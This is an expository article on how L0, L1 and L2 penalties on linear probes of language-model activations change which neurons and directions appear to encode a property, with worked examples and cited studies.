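# How L0, L1 and L2 penalties on linear probes change what a representation seems to contain

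## Linear probes and the conclusions drawn from them

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they predict some property of the network's input. The network stays frozen while the probe is trained. Researchers usually fit the probe's weights with a penalty, a term that discourages large weights or limits how many can be nonzero. The penalty is ordinarily meant to improve prediction on new data. But people also interpret the weights themselves, looking at which are large and which way the weight vector points, and a different penalty can change both.

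*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the practice of fitting a separate linear classifier at every layer of a network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the broader idea to two studies of word embeddings from 2015.

### Reading French from a language model

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. The list that one layer produces for one input is a representation, and each coordinate of the list is a neuron. A representation with 4,096 neurons is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called activation space.

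*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's activations reveal that a text is in French. The researchers used the Pythia models, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran passages from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament documents, through each model and averaged every neuron's activation over the tokens of a passage, which gave a single vector $h$ for each passage, labeled French or not French. After averaging, a neuron active only on French nouns would look much like a neuron active on all French text, so the researchers later recorded the activations token by token.

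The probe gives each neuron a weight, multiplies each activation by its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant $b$:

$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b = w\cdot h + b.$$

The probe predicts "French" if the score $s$ is positive. A neuron with a large positive weight raises the score when it is active, and a neuron with weight zero does not affect it. The function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score into a probability.

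### Losses and penalties

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make a measure of error, the loss, as small as possible. For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is the logistic loss. With $n$ labelled passages, and labels $y_i = +1$ for French and $-1$ for anything else, it is

$$L(w,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\bigr).$$

A passage with a large score of the correct sign adds almost nothing to this sum. A score of zero adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, and a large score of the wrong sign adds roughly its own size. For a numerical property the usual choice is the squared error,

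$$L(w,b)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot h_i+b-f_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the true value. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used squared error to read people's birth years from the activations that the language model Llama-2-7B produces for their names.

A penalised probe minimises the loss plus a second term:

$$\min_{w,b}\; L(w,b)+\lambda P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the penalty and λ is the penalty strength. The L2 penalty (ridge) is the sum of the squared weights, the L1 penalty (lasso) is the sum of their absolute values, and the L0 penalty is the number of nonzero weights. The penalty normally excludes the constant $b$. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. As λ grows, a weight has to reduce the loss by more to offset its penalty.

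The penalty can also be imposed as a constraint, by minimising $L(w,b)$ subject to $P(w)\le t$. For L1 and L2 the two forms are equivalent, and each penalty strength λ has a matching limit $t$ that depends on the data. *A Feasible Level Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex Sparse Constrained Optimization* (2020) notes that this correspondence fails for nonconvex penalties, and the L0 count is nonconvex. According to the survey *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (2021), the L0 versions share solutions only under certain assumptions.

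Limiting the number of neurons a probe can use can select a different probe than adding a penalty of λ per neuron to its loss. Suppose the best probe with no neurons has a loss of 1.0, the best with one neuron 0.9, and the best with two 0.3. A limit of one neuron selects the one-neuron probe. No penalty does, because the two-neuron probe has the lowest total when λ is below 0.35, and the probe with no neurons has the lowest when λ is above it. Researchers who want to know how well a single neuron can do therefore set the limit directly, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their "k-sparse" probes, which use at most $k$ neurons.

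Published penalty strengths need to be read with their conventions in mind. Much software asks for $C$, the inverse of the strength, so a larger $C$ means a weaker penalty. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) uses a typical specification, logistic regression with L2 regularisation and $C$ = 1.0. In software, $C$ usually multiplies a loss summed over examples. A fixed $C$ of 1 then corresponds, up to a constant factor, to λ = 1/n in the averaged formula above, so the penalty per example weakens as the dataset grows. Emneby and colleagues also sum their loss, so their λ of 10,000, for a dataset of 8,000 names, would be 1.25 on an averaged loss.

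### Why the test data must be new

A probe's accuracy on its training examples is little evidence of what the representation contains. A linear classifier with 4,096 neurons as inputs and a constant has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can separate any 4,097 points under any labelling unless the points happen to line up in some special way. If the labels are random, separation remains likely up to about twice that many points. A probe trained on a few hundred passages labelled "French" and "not French" at random would therefore classify all of them correctly.

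Real probing datasets are often linearly separable. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked six datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear classifier with a very weak penalty reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. The count is reported as a diagnostic because some of the fits had not fully converged. On separable data, an unpenalised logistic probe has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights of a separating probe always lowers the loss further. Any positive L2 penalty restores a finite solution.

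The standard remedy is to split the examples into training, validation and test sets. Researchers fit the weights on the training set, compare values of λ on the validation set, and use the test set only for the final score. Gao and colleagues used about 64 per cent of their examples for training, 16 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. Where data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, for example, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for scoring. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on examples outside the training data, and a property is decodable if a probe can predict it on such examples.

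Emneby and colleagues scaled the birth years to a variance of one, so always guessing the average gives a loss of 1. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the names. The unpenalised probe had a loss of 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe had losses of 0.27 and 0.28. The unpenalised probe's much higher loss on the remaining names shows that it overfitted, even though there were more training names (about 6,400) than neurons (4,096).

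Held-out examples must also be new in any respect that a probe could exploit, such as their source or subject. If paragraphs from one speech appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can score higher by recognising the speech. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, Gao and colleagues' probe outperformed a more elaborate nonlinear method by 1.94 percentage points under a random split. When they kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split, the lead shrank to 0.01 points.

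### Three conclusions from one fit

Researchers use a fitted probe to support up to three conclusions: that the representation contains the property, that certain neurons carry it, and that it lies along a certain direction in activation space.

Researchers infer that a representation contains a property when a linear probe predicts that property accurately on held-out data. Belinkov points out that they have taken good accuracy to indicate the quality of a representation, or the readability or extractability of its information, often without defining these terms, and asks how to interpret a score of 87.8 on its own. A score needs a baseline because even random transformations can make classes easier to separate. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across untrained layers. The score also depends on the probe.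 A penalty that is too weak lets the probe fit noise, one that is too strong can suppress a real signal, and a probe limited to one neuron will miss a property spread over fifty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists "not encoded, because the probe did badly" among the inappropriate uses of probing.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show which property of the examples it detects. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* examines probes for three modes of reasoning, using examples from three question sets that differ in format. If the same kind of probe can predict a question's source as accurately as its reasoning mode, the accuracy doesn't show which of the two the probe detects. Changing the penalty can't fix this, because the confound is in the dataset.

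The evidence for claims about neurons is the probe's individual weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) is an example that uses the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list, mostly zeros, and each entry is a latent. The researchers chose $C$ by cross-validation, fitted a logistic probe, and kept the 500 latents with the largest positive weights. They then tested latents individually on validation data. This was sensible because the accuracy of the whole probe doesn't show whether its weights are ranked correctly.

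Claims about direction use the whole weight vector divided by its length, $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$. Moving a representation along $v$ raises the probe's score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction. Many researchers treat $v$ as the direction that encodes the property, and some try to steer the network's output by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the network runs.

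Even in a representation with two neurons, equally accurate probes can lead to different conclusions about which neurons encode a property and along which direction. Suppose both neurons always have the same activation, high for French passages and low for others. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then give identical scores on every passage, and so the same accuracy. The first set suggests that the first neuron encodes the property, the second set suggests that the second neuron does, and the third suggests that both do. The first two directions are at right angles, and the third lies 45 degrees from each. All three sets fit the data equally well, so the weights the probe learns depend on the penalty.

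Exact duplicates are rare in real networks, but correlated neurons are common, and having too few training examples has a similar effect. When there are fewer training examples than neurons, some nonzero vectors $u$ satisfy $u\cdot h_i=0$ for every training example $i$. Adding such a $u$ to the weights changes the probe's direction without changing its scores on the training examples.

How much the penalty strength λ matters in practice varies. Gao and colleagues compared a fixed λ with one tuned on validation data. Across six models and six datasets, tuning raised accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.52 percentage points. In half of those settings, they also refitted each probe twenty times, leaving out a random fifth of the examples each time. The resulting directions were more reproducible with the tuned λ, with a median cosine similarity of 0.90 (an angle of roughly 26 degrees), compared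 with 0.81 (roughly 36 degrees) for the fixed one.

### Decodable and used

Recovering a property with a probe does not show that the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such encoder with 82.8 per cent accuracy, against 82.9 per cent for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50 per cent for guessing. The probe had a hidden layer, so it was not linear, but the objection applies equally to linear probes. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the encoders started with. With random initial embeddings, accuracy for the same type of encoder, trained on the full data, fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per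 cent.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the activations along a chosen direction, or at a chosen neuron, and see whether the network's output changes as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues fixed a single French-detecting neuron at zero. In a 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8 per cent, with little effect on other languages, so the model had been using the neuron. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by only 0.2 per cent, so the neuron accounted for very little of how that model handled French, even though it was an excellent indicator of the language.

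Probe accuracy may also fail to show at which layers interventions have the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested probes on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe with access to all the coordinates scored 1.000 at each of 32 layers, but the effect of interventions was concentrated around layer 5.

For some purposes decodability is enough. A monitor that flags dangerous inputs needs a reliable signal, and it makes no difference to the monitor whether the network relies on that signal too. Claims about how a network works need more, and here the penalty comes in again, because many interventions take their direction from a probe. Amnesic probing, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues review, removes the part of the representation that lies along the probe's weight vector,

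$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and then measures whether the network performs worse. If it does not, the network may have no use for the property, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. It is also possible that $w$ was a poor choice of direction. Emneby and colleagues' unpenalised probe could decode birth years from names it had never seen, yet when they replaced a name's activation along its direction with the value from another name, the decade that Llama-2-7B predicted hardly moved. The same exchange along the direction of a ridge probe, with λ chosen for its effect under intervention, did shift the prediction towards the second person's decade. Anyone who had run only the unpenalised probe could have concluded that the model does not use the information.

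## How the three penalties choose different weights from the same data

The three penalties are easiest to compare when neurons are uncorrelated, because a short formula then gives each weight. In that case, the choice of penalty affects only how many neurons the probe uses and how large their weights are. When neurons are correlated, it can also affect which neurons get the largest weights.

### Uncorrelated neurons

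Suppose each neuron has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training examples, no two neurons are correlated, and the target $f$ is a numerical property that also has mean 0 and variance 1. The probe's constant is then zero. Write $b_j$ for the weight that neuron $j$ receives from an unpenalised fit. It equals the neuron's correlation with the target, and the squared error of any set of weights $w$ is

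$$L(w)=1-\sum_j b_j^2+\sum_j (w_j-b_j)^2.$$

The best linear probe has an error of $1-\sum_j b_j^2$. The last sum is the error added by moving the weights away from that probe. Each term in this sum involves only one neuron, so the penalised problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron.

Ridge minimises $(w_j-b_j)^2+\lambda w_j^2$. The derivative is zero when $(w_j-b_j)+\lambda w_j=0$, which gives

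$$w_j=\frac{b_j}{1+\lambda}.$$

For the lasso it is convenient to halve the squared error and minimise $\tfrac12(w_j-b_j)^2+\lambda|w_j|$. Take a positive $b_j$. At any positive weight the derivative is $w_j-b_j+\lambda$, which is zero at $w_j=b_j-\lambda$. If $b_j$ is smaller than λ, the derivative is positive at every positive weight, so any such weight adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, and the best weight is zero. The same reasoning applies to negative weights, so

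$$w_j=\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j|-\lambda,\,0).$$

With the full squared error the lasso subtracts λ/2, and the same probe needs a λ twice as large.

Under an L0 limit of $k$ neurons, setting an unpenalised weight $b_j$ to zero adds $b_j^2$ to the error, while keeping it adds nothing. The best probe therefore keeps the $k$ weights with the largest absolute values unchanged and sets the others to zero. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Robert Tibshirani, 1996), which introduced the lasso, compares this rule with those for ridge (L2), which scales the weights by a constant factor, and the lasso (L1), which moves them towards zero by a constant amount.

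Logistic probes have no such formulas, but the L1 penalty produces zeros in them for the same reason. Each extra unit of weight adds λ to the L1 penalty, however small the weight already is. The rate at which the L2 penalty increases approaches zero as the weight does, so a neuron with even a faint correlation receives some weight.

The table uses four neurons with unpenalised weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The squares of these weights add up to 0.90, so together the neurons explain 90 per cent of the target's variance. The last column gives the variance explained after refitting without a penalty on only the neurons with nonzero weights.

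| Probe | Weights | Neurons used | Variance explained | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 | 4 | 67.5% | 90% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.35 | 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0 | 2 | 55.5% | 80% |
| L0, k = 1 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 64% | 64% |

A reader who saw only the ridge probe would conclude that the representation spreads the property over four neurons. Ridge has halved every weight, so the probe has the same direction as the unpenalised one. (This depends on the neurons being uncorrelated and equally variable. In general, ridge shrinks a probe most along directions in which the activations vary little, which changes its direction.) The lasso probe suggests that two neurons represent the property, one with nine times the weight of the other, although the unpenalised ratio is two to one. Its direction is 28 degrees from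 that of the unpenalised probe. A reader who saw only the L0 probe would conclude that a single neuron detects the property and explains 64 per cent of the variance. The direction of this probe is 32 degrees from that of the unpenalised one.

Each of these is a fair description of its probe. The third neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with the property, so its zero weight in the lasso doesn't mean that it is unrelated to the property. The number of neurons the lasso uses depends on λ, so "two neurons" describes the probe rather than the representation. The lasso uses one neuron for any λ between 0.4 and 0.8, two between 0.3 and 0.4, three between 0.1 and 0.3, and all four below 0.1.

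However, as long as the neurons are uncorrelated, their order is the same under all three penalties, and only the length of the list varies. The constrained and penalised forms of L0 also agree here, though they can differ when neurons are correlated. A penalty between 0.16 and 0.64 per neuron (the squares of 0.4 and 0.8) selects the same single neuron as a limit of one neuron.

### Correlated neurons

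When two neurons are identical copies, only the penalty can favor one split of the probe's weight between them over another. Suppose the pair needs a total weight of 0.8. Ridge (L2) puts 0.4 on each copy, because $0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32$ while $0.8^2+0^2=0.64$. Under L1, splitting the weight into 0.4 and 0.4 gives the same penalty as 0.8 and 0, or 0.5 and 0.3, so the software returns whichever split its algorithm reaches. An L0 constraint of one neuron puts the whole 0.8 on either copy.

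Ranking neurons by the size of their ridge weights can therefore be very misleading. If we replace the strongest neuron in the earlier example with four identical copies and fit a ridge probe with a very weak penalty, each copy gets a weight of about 0.2, while the next two neurons keep their weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The best single predictor then ranks below two weaker ones because there are four copies of it.

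The penalties also give different weights when one neuron is an imperfect copy of another. Suppose neuron B has a correlation of 0.95 with neuron A, and the target depends on A alone, with weight 0.8. B then has a correlation of 0.76 with the target, but only because it is correlated with A. The unpenalised weights are 0.8 for A and 0 for B. Ridge with λ = 1 gives 0.28 and 0.25, so B looks nearly as important as A. The lasso with λ = 0.35 gives 0.45 and 0.

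Which answer is better depends on the aim. The lasso's answer is the right one for finding the neuron that makes the other redundant, though in a small sample chance can reverse the order of the two correlations, 0.80 and 0.76, and the lasso would then keep B. But it is misleading if the aim is to find everything that carries the property, perhaps to delete it, because setting A to zero would leave B, which explains 58 per cent of the variance by itself.

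Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, called the tendency to give correlated inputs similar weights the grouping effect. They had gene data in mind, where thousands of genes act in correlated groups and there may be fewer than a hundred samples. They proved that identical inputs receive identical weights under any strictly convex penalty, meaning one whose value at the midpoint between any two different sets of weights is below the average of its values at those two sets. The L2 penalty is strictly convex, but the L1 penalty isn't, because it stays at 0.8 along the line from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8).

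The elastic net, which they proposed, adds both penalties, with separate strengths λ₁ for L1 and λ₂ for L2. Any positive λ₂ makes the sum strictly convex, and the L1 part still produces zeros. The grouping extends to neurons that are merely similar. For standardised neurons and a target of variance 1, if neurons $i$ and $j$ have correlation ρ and nonzero weights of the same sign, Zou and Hastie's argument gives

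$$|w_i-w_j|\le\frac{1}{\lambda_2}\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

At λ₂ = 1, the two weights can differ by at most 0.14 when ρ is 0.99 and by at most 0.45 when ρ is 0.9. Weakening the L2 penalty to λ₂ = 0.01 raises the bound for ρ = 0.99 to 14, which is too large to constrain weights of ordinary size.

For uncorrelated neurons, the elastic net subtracts as the lasso does and then divides as ridge does. With λ₁ = 0.35 and λ₂ = 1, the four weights would become 0.225, 0.025, 0 and 0. Zou and Hastie found that this double shrinkage hurt prediction, so they multiplied the weights by 1 + λ₂ to undo part of it. The correction matters little for interpretation because it changes neither which neurons are selected nor the probe's direction.

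They also pointed out that when there are more inputs than examples, the lasso selects at most as many inputs as there are examples, which matters for small probing datasets. A lasso regression on 300 passages can select at most 300 of 4,096 neurons, even if a thousand carry the property. The elastic net does not have this limit.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues introduced the elastic net to probing in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) because they expected networks to contain both single specialised neurons and groups that share a property, and wanted a probe that could find either. The choice of penalty does affect which neurons a probe ranks highest on real activations. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues found that the top neurons of lasso and elastic-net probes overlapped by up to 64 per cent, while those of ridge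 probes overlapped with other methods' choices by at most 29 per cent.

### Why the best small set is hard to find

When neurons are uncorrelated, sorting them by their individual usefulness finds the best $k$. Sorting is not reliable when they are correlated, because a neuron's usefulness then depends on which others are in the set.

A simulated example from Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, shows how. Treat its three inputs as neurons. The first two are independent with variance 1, and the third is mostly a mixture of them:

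$$h_3=\tfrac23h_1+\tfrac23h_2+\tfrac13e,$$

where $e$ is independent noise of variance 1. The target is $f=2h_1+3h_2$ plus noise, also of variance 1, so the third neuron contributes nothing of its own. Yet it is the best single predictor. It explains 79 per cent of the variance, against 64 per cent for the second neuron and 29 per cent for the first. The best pair is the first and second, at 93 per cent. A search that starts from the best single neuron and adds the best partner ends with the third and second, at 87 per cent.

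To be certain of finding the best set, one therefore has to consider whole sets of neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion triples and nearly $10^{16}$ sets of five. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

Exact methods nonetheless avoid most of the enumeration through branch and bound. The algorithm fixes some neurons as in or out of the set and computes a lower bound on the loss of every set consistent with those choices. If the bound is no lower than the loss of the best set found so far, it discards all of those sets; otherwise it fixes another neuron and repeats. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) notes that standard statistical software was limited to about 30 inputs. The paper's method solved problems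 with hundreds of inputs to proven optimality in minutes. With one or two thousand inputs and at most a hundred examples, it found near-optimal sets in minutes but needed hours for the proof.

The newest methods run on graphics processors and cover a wider class of models that includes logistic regression. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, process many branches at once and report that this is 10 to 100 times faster than processing them one at a time. Their method can also collect every set of $k$ inputs whose loss is close to the best. For interpretation, that list may be more useful than the optimum itself, because even when one set of neurons is proven best, a quite different set could be almost as good. Probing studies usually rely on faster approximate searches.

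### L1 as the convex substitute

The L0 constraint makes the best probe hard to find because it is not convex. With two neurons and a limit of one, the weights (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both allowed, but their midpoint (0.4, 0.4) is not, so an algorithm cannot move in a straight line from one allowed probe to the other. In a convex problem, the midpoint of two allowed probes is always allowed, and its penalised loss is at most the average of theirs, so any probe that no small change can improve is the best overall.

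If each weight in this two-neuron case is at most 1 in size, the allowed probes form a cross along the two axes. The smallest convex region containing the cross is the diamond with the same four tips, which is the L1 constraint $|w_1|+|w_2|\le 1$. Bertsimas and colleagues generalize this to probes with at most $k$ nonzero weights, each at most $M$ in size. The smallest convex region is then the set of weights that are each at most $M$ in size and whose absolute values sum to at most $kM$. The lasso keeps only the limit on the sum.

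The diamond also explains why the lasso still produces zeros. Weights with equal squared error form ellipses around the unpenalised solution, and the lasso solution is where an expanding ellipse first touches the diamond. Robert Tibshirani showed that they often touch at a corner, where one weight is zero. The ridge constraint is a circle, which has no corners. Since the diamond's corners lie on the neuron axes, the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates. Ryan Tibshirani's *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* points out that L1 is the only penalty of the form $\sum_j|w_j|^p$ that is convex and gives sparse solutions, because sparsity requires $p\le1$ and convexity requires $p\ge1$.

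Statisticians disagree about how much this substitution worsens the results. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues, L0 gave sparser models with better predictions. They also argued that the lasso needs many extra variables to predict well when inputs are noisy and correlated. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) likewise warn in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* that convex substitutes can give poor solutions when inputs are numerous or highly correlated.

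*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) repeated the simulations over a wider range of noise levels and found that L0 generally predicted better when the signal was strong and the lasso when it was weak. It concluded that the lasso is more than an approximation to L0 when the data are noisy, because shrinking the weights improves prediction. A small change in the data can also make an L0 fit switch to a different set of inputs, whereas a lasso fit changes continuously. The best method overall was a simplified "relaxed" lasso, which averages the lasso weights with those of an unpenalised refit on the inputs the lasso selected. In the four-neuron example, a full refit raises the variance explained from 55.5 to 80 per cent.

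These results probably favour L0 and refitting more in probing than in most of statistics, because a probe can explain more of the variance. Hastie and colleagues regard 20 per cent of variance explained as typical of noisy observational data and 50 per cent as rare. Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe for birth years explained about 72 per cent on new names. But many properties are harder to read than birth years, and a small probing dataset also weakens the case for L0.

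### When the lasso finds the right neurons

Good prediction does not guarantee that the lasso has chosen the right inputs. Zhao and Yu asked when it does, for a target that really is a weighted sum of a few inputs plus noise. Call the set of relevant neurons $S$. Let $C_{SS}$ be the matrix of correlations among them, $C_{jS}$ the row of correlations between an irrelevant neuron $j$ and the relevant ones, and $\operatorname{sign}(w_S)$ the signs of the true weights. The irrepresentable condition is

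$$\bigl|\,C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_S)\bigr|<1\quad\text{for every irrelevant neuron } j.$$

In words: predict the irrelevant neuron from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, reverse the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight, and add the coefficients up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. If it does for every irrelevant neuron, the lasso finds the right set, with the right signs, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, provided λ grows at a suitable rate. If it does not, no choice of λ makes success certain in this way, however much data there is. (A technical gap separates the two halves of the result, so the condition is "almost" necessary and sufficient.)

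In the three-neuron example, regressing the third neuron on the other two gives coefficients of ⅔ and ⅔. The true weights, 2 and 3, are both positive, so the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 simulated examples, the lasso selected the third neuron first as the penalty weakened and never dropped it. When Zhao and Yu changed the weights to −2 and 3 but kept the same correlations among the neurons, the total became 0 and the lasso selected the right pair. An L0 limit of two would select the right pair in either case, given enough data.

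They trace the failure to shrinkage. The lasso makes the weights of the relevant neurons too small to explain all of the target, so an irrelevant neuron that correlates with them gets weight for explaining some of the rest. One remedy they discuss is to select a set of neurons with the lasso and then search that set for the best subset.

The condition is hard to meet in large representations. It is guaranteed to hold if every pairwise correlation is smaller in absolute value than $1/(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the number of relevant neurons. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant neurons, 0.05 for ten and 0.01 for fifty. The condition can still hold when correlations exceed the limit, so Zhao and Yu also tested how often it held for random correlation matrices. It held in every draw with 8 inputs, one of them relevant. With 256 inputs, it held in 19.5 per cent of draws when 32 were relevant and in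 none when 64 were. Random matrices only roughly approximate the correlations between a network's activations, but a typical layer has many more than 256 neurons.

Nobody can check the condition for a real probe without already knowing which neurons are relevant. There may also be no small set of relevant neurons to recover. In Zhao and Yu's setting the inputs generate the target, but in probing the label and the activations both depend on the text. A network can respond to French with three neurons or three thousand, and a lasso probe with a strong enough penalty will select only a few in either case.

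## L2 penalties and the direction a probe finds

An L2 penalty rarely sets a weight to zero, so it affects interpretation mainly by changing the direction of the weight vector. The size of this change depends on how unevenly the activations vary. In real networks, they can vary thousands of times more along some directions than along others.

### The weight on each principal component

Principal components are perpendicular directions in activation space along which the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated. The first is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Rotating the axes doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so the L2 penalty is the same whether we write the weights in terms of neurons or principal components. Ridge regression on correlated neurons is therefore equivalent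 to ridge regression on uncorrelated components with very different variances.

Emneby and colleagues use this to find the ridge weight on any component. Centre the activations and the target so that the probe needs no constant, and write $z_j$ for example $j$'s coordinate along the component and $f_j$ for its target. With squared errors summed over $n$ examples, the part of the penalised loss that involves this component's weight $w$ is, up to a constant,

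$$\sum_{j=1}^n (wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2.$$

The derivative is zero when $\sum_j z_j(wz_j-f_j)+\lambda w=0$. Solving for $w$ and dividing top and bottom by $n$ gives

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

Without the penalty, a component's weight is the covariance divided by the variance alone. Under ridge, a component keeps nearly all of that weight if its variance is far above λ/n, half if its variance equals λ/n, and almost none if its variance is far below λ/n. If the loss is an average instead of a sum, λ replaces λ/n.

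For example, a probe might be fitted to 100 examples with λ = 10, so that λ/n is 0.1, and a target of variance 1. The activations vary a lot along one component, which has a real relation to the target. They hardly vary along the other, and its covariance with the target is due to chance.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with target | Unpenalised weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
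| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

The unpenalised probe points 88 degrees away from the loud component, and the ridge probe 2 degrees away.

A chance covariance of 0.001 is not unusual here. For a component unrelated to the target, the sample covariance is typically about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_z^2$ gives a typical unpenalised weight of $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches zero. Under ridge the divisor cannot fall below $\lambda/n$, so the typical weight is at most about $\sigma_z\sigma_f\sqrt n/\lambda$, which approaches zero as $\sigma_z$ does. Emneby and colleagues credit the discovery of this instability to Hoerl and Kennard's 1970 paper on ridge regression.

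The problem barely affects prediction error. The probe in the example would have an error of 0.91 on new data if it used only the loud component, and the quiet component's weight of 10 raises this to only 0.92. The effect on interventions is much larger. Suppose the network relies on the loud component, and we replace one example's value along the unpenalised direction with another example's value. This shifts the loud component about a thousand times less than the same replacement along the ridge direction, because the activations barely vary along the unpenalised direction and little of the resulting movement is along the loud component.

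### Very strong and very weak penalties

As λ grows, the variance in the formula's denominator matters less, and the weights become proportional to the components' covariances with the target. The direction they approach need not be one of high variance. A high-variance component that is uncorrelated with the target gets no weight at any λ. For a yes-or-no property, the vector of covariances is parallel to the difference between the two class means, so the direction found by ridge regression on the labels approaches the mean difference as λ grows.

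Logistic probes have the same limit. A strong penalty keeps every score $s$ close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly quadratic:

$$\log(1+e^{-ys})\approx\log 2-\frac{ys}{2}+\frac{s^2}{8}.$$

Xie, Yu and Deng (2019), in *A Matrix-Operation Fast Approximated Solution for Logistic Regression with Strong L2 Regularization*, used such an expansion to solve for the weights directly. They left out the constant, centred the activations and summed the loss over examples. Written component by component, with labels $y$ coded as 0 and 1, their solution is

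$$w\approx\frac{4\operatorname{cov}(z,y)}{\operatorname{var}(z)+8\lambda/n}.$$

This is the ridge formula with a rescaled covariance and penalty. A strongly penalised logistic probe therefore suppresses low-variance components, as ridge regression does, and its direction approaches the difference between the class means as the penalty grows.

*The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to any differentiable loss, because all such losses behave like squared error once the weights are small enough. In its model, each class is a round cloud of points. When the two clouds had the same number of points, increasing λ without limit lowered the error to the minimum any method could reach, because the difference between the class means is the best direction for round clouds. When the classes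 were even slightly unequal in size, a very large λ made the classifier assign every example to the larger class, so the error was 40 per cent if the smaller class held 40 per cent of the examples.

This happens because the penalty shrinks the weights but not the constant, so as the penalty grows, every score eventually takes the constant's sign. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, found the same behaviour in support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with a different loss. They proved that when the classes are balanced and the penalty is strong enough, the direction equals the mean difference. With unbalanced classes the direction stays close to the mean difference, but the constant ruins the classification. Poor accuracy under a strong penalty is therefore weak evidence that a probe's direction is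 wrong, and refitting only the constant may restore the accuracy.

As the L2 penalty strength λ approaches zero, the direction a logistic probe finds depends on whether a linear classifier can separate the training data, as it often can in probing. If it can, the weights grow without bound, but Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which puts the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training example.

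When the weight vector is long, the example nearest the boundary dominates the loss. With weights of length $t$, a correctly classified example at distance $m$ from the boundary contributes about $e^{-tm}$. Suppose the nearest of 100 examples is at distance 1 for one direction and 0.9 for another. The first direction has a total loss of at most about $100e^{-t}$, and the second has at least about $e^{-0.9t}$. Once $t$ exceeds about 46, the first direction has the lower loss wherever the other examples lie.

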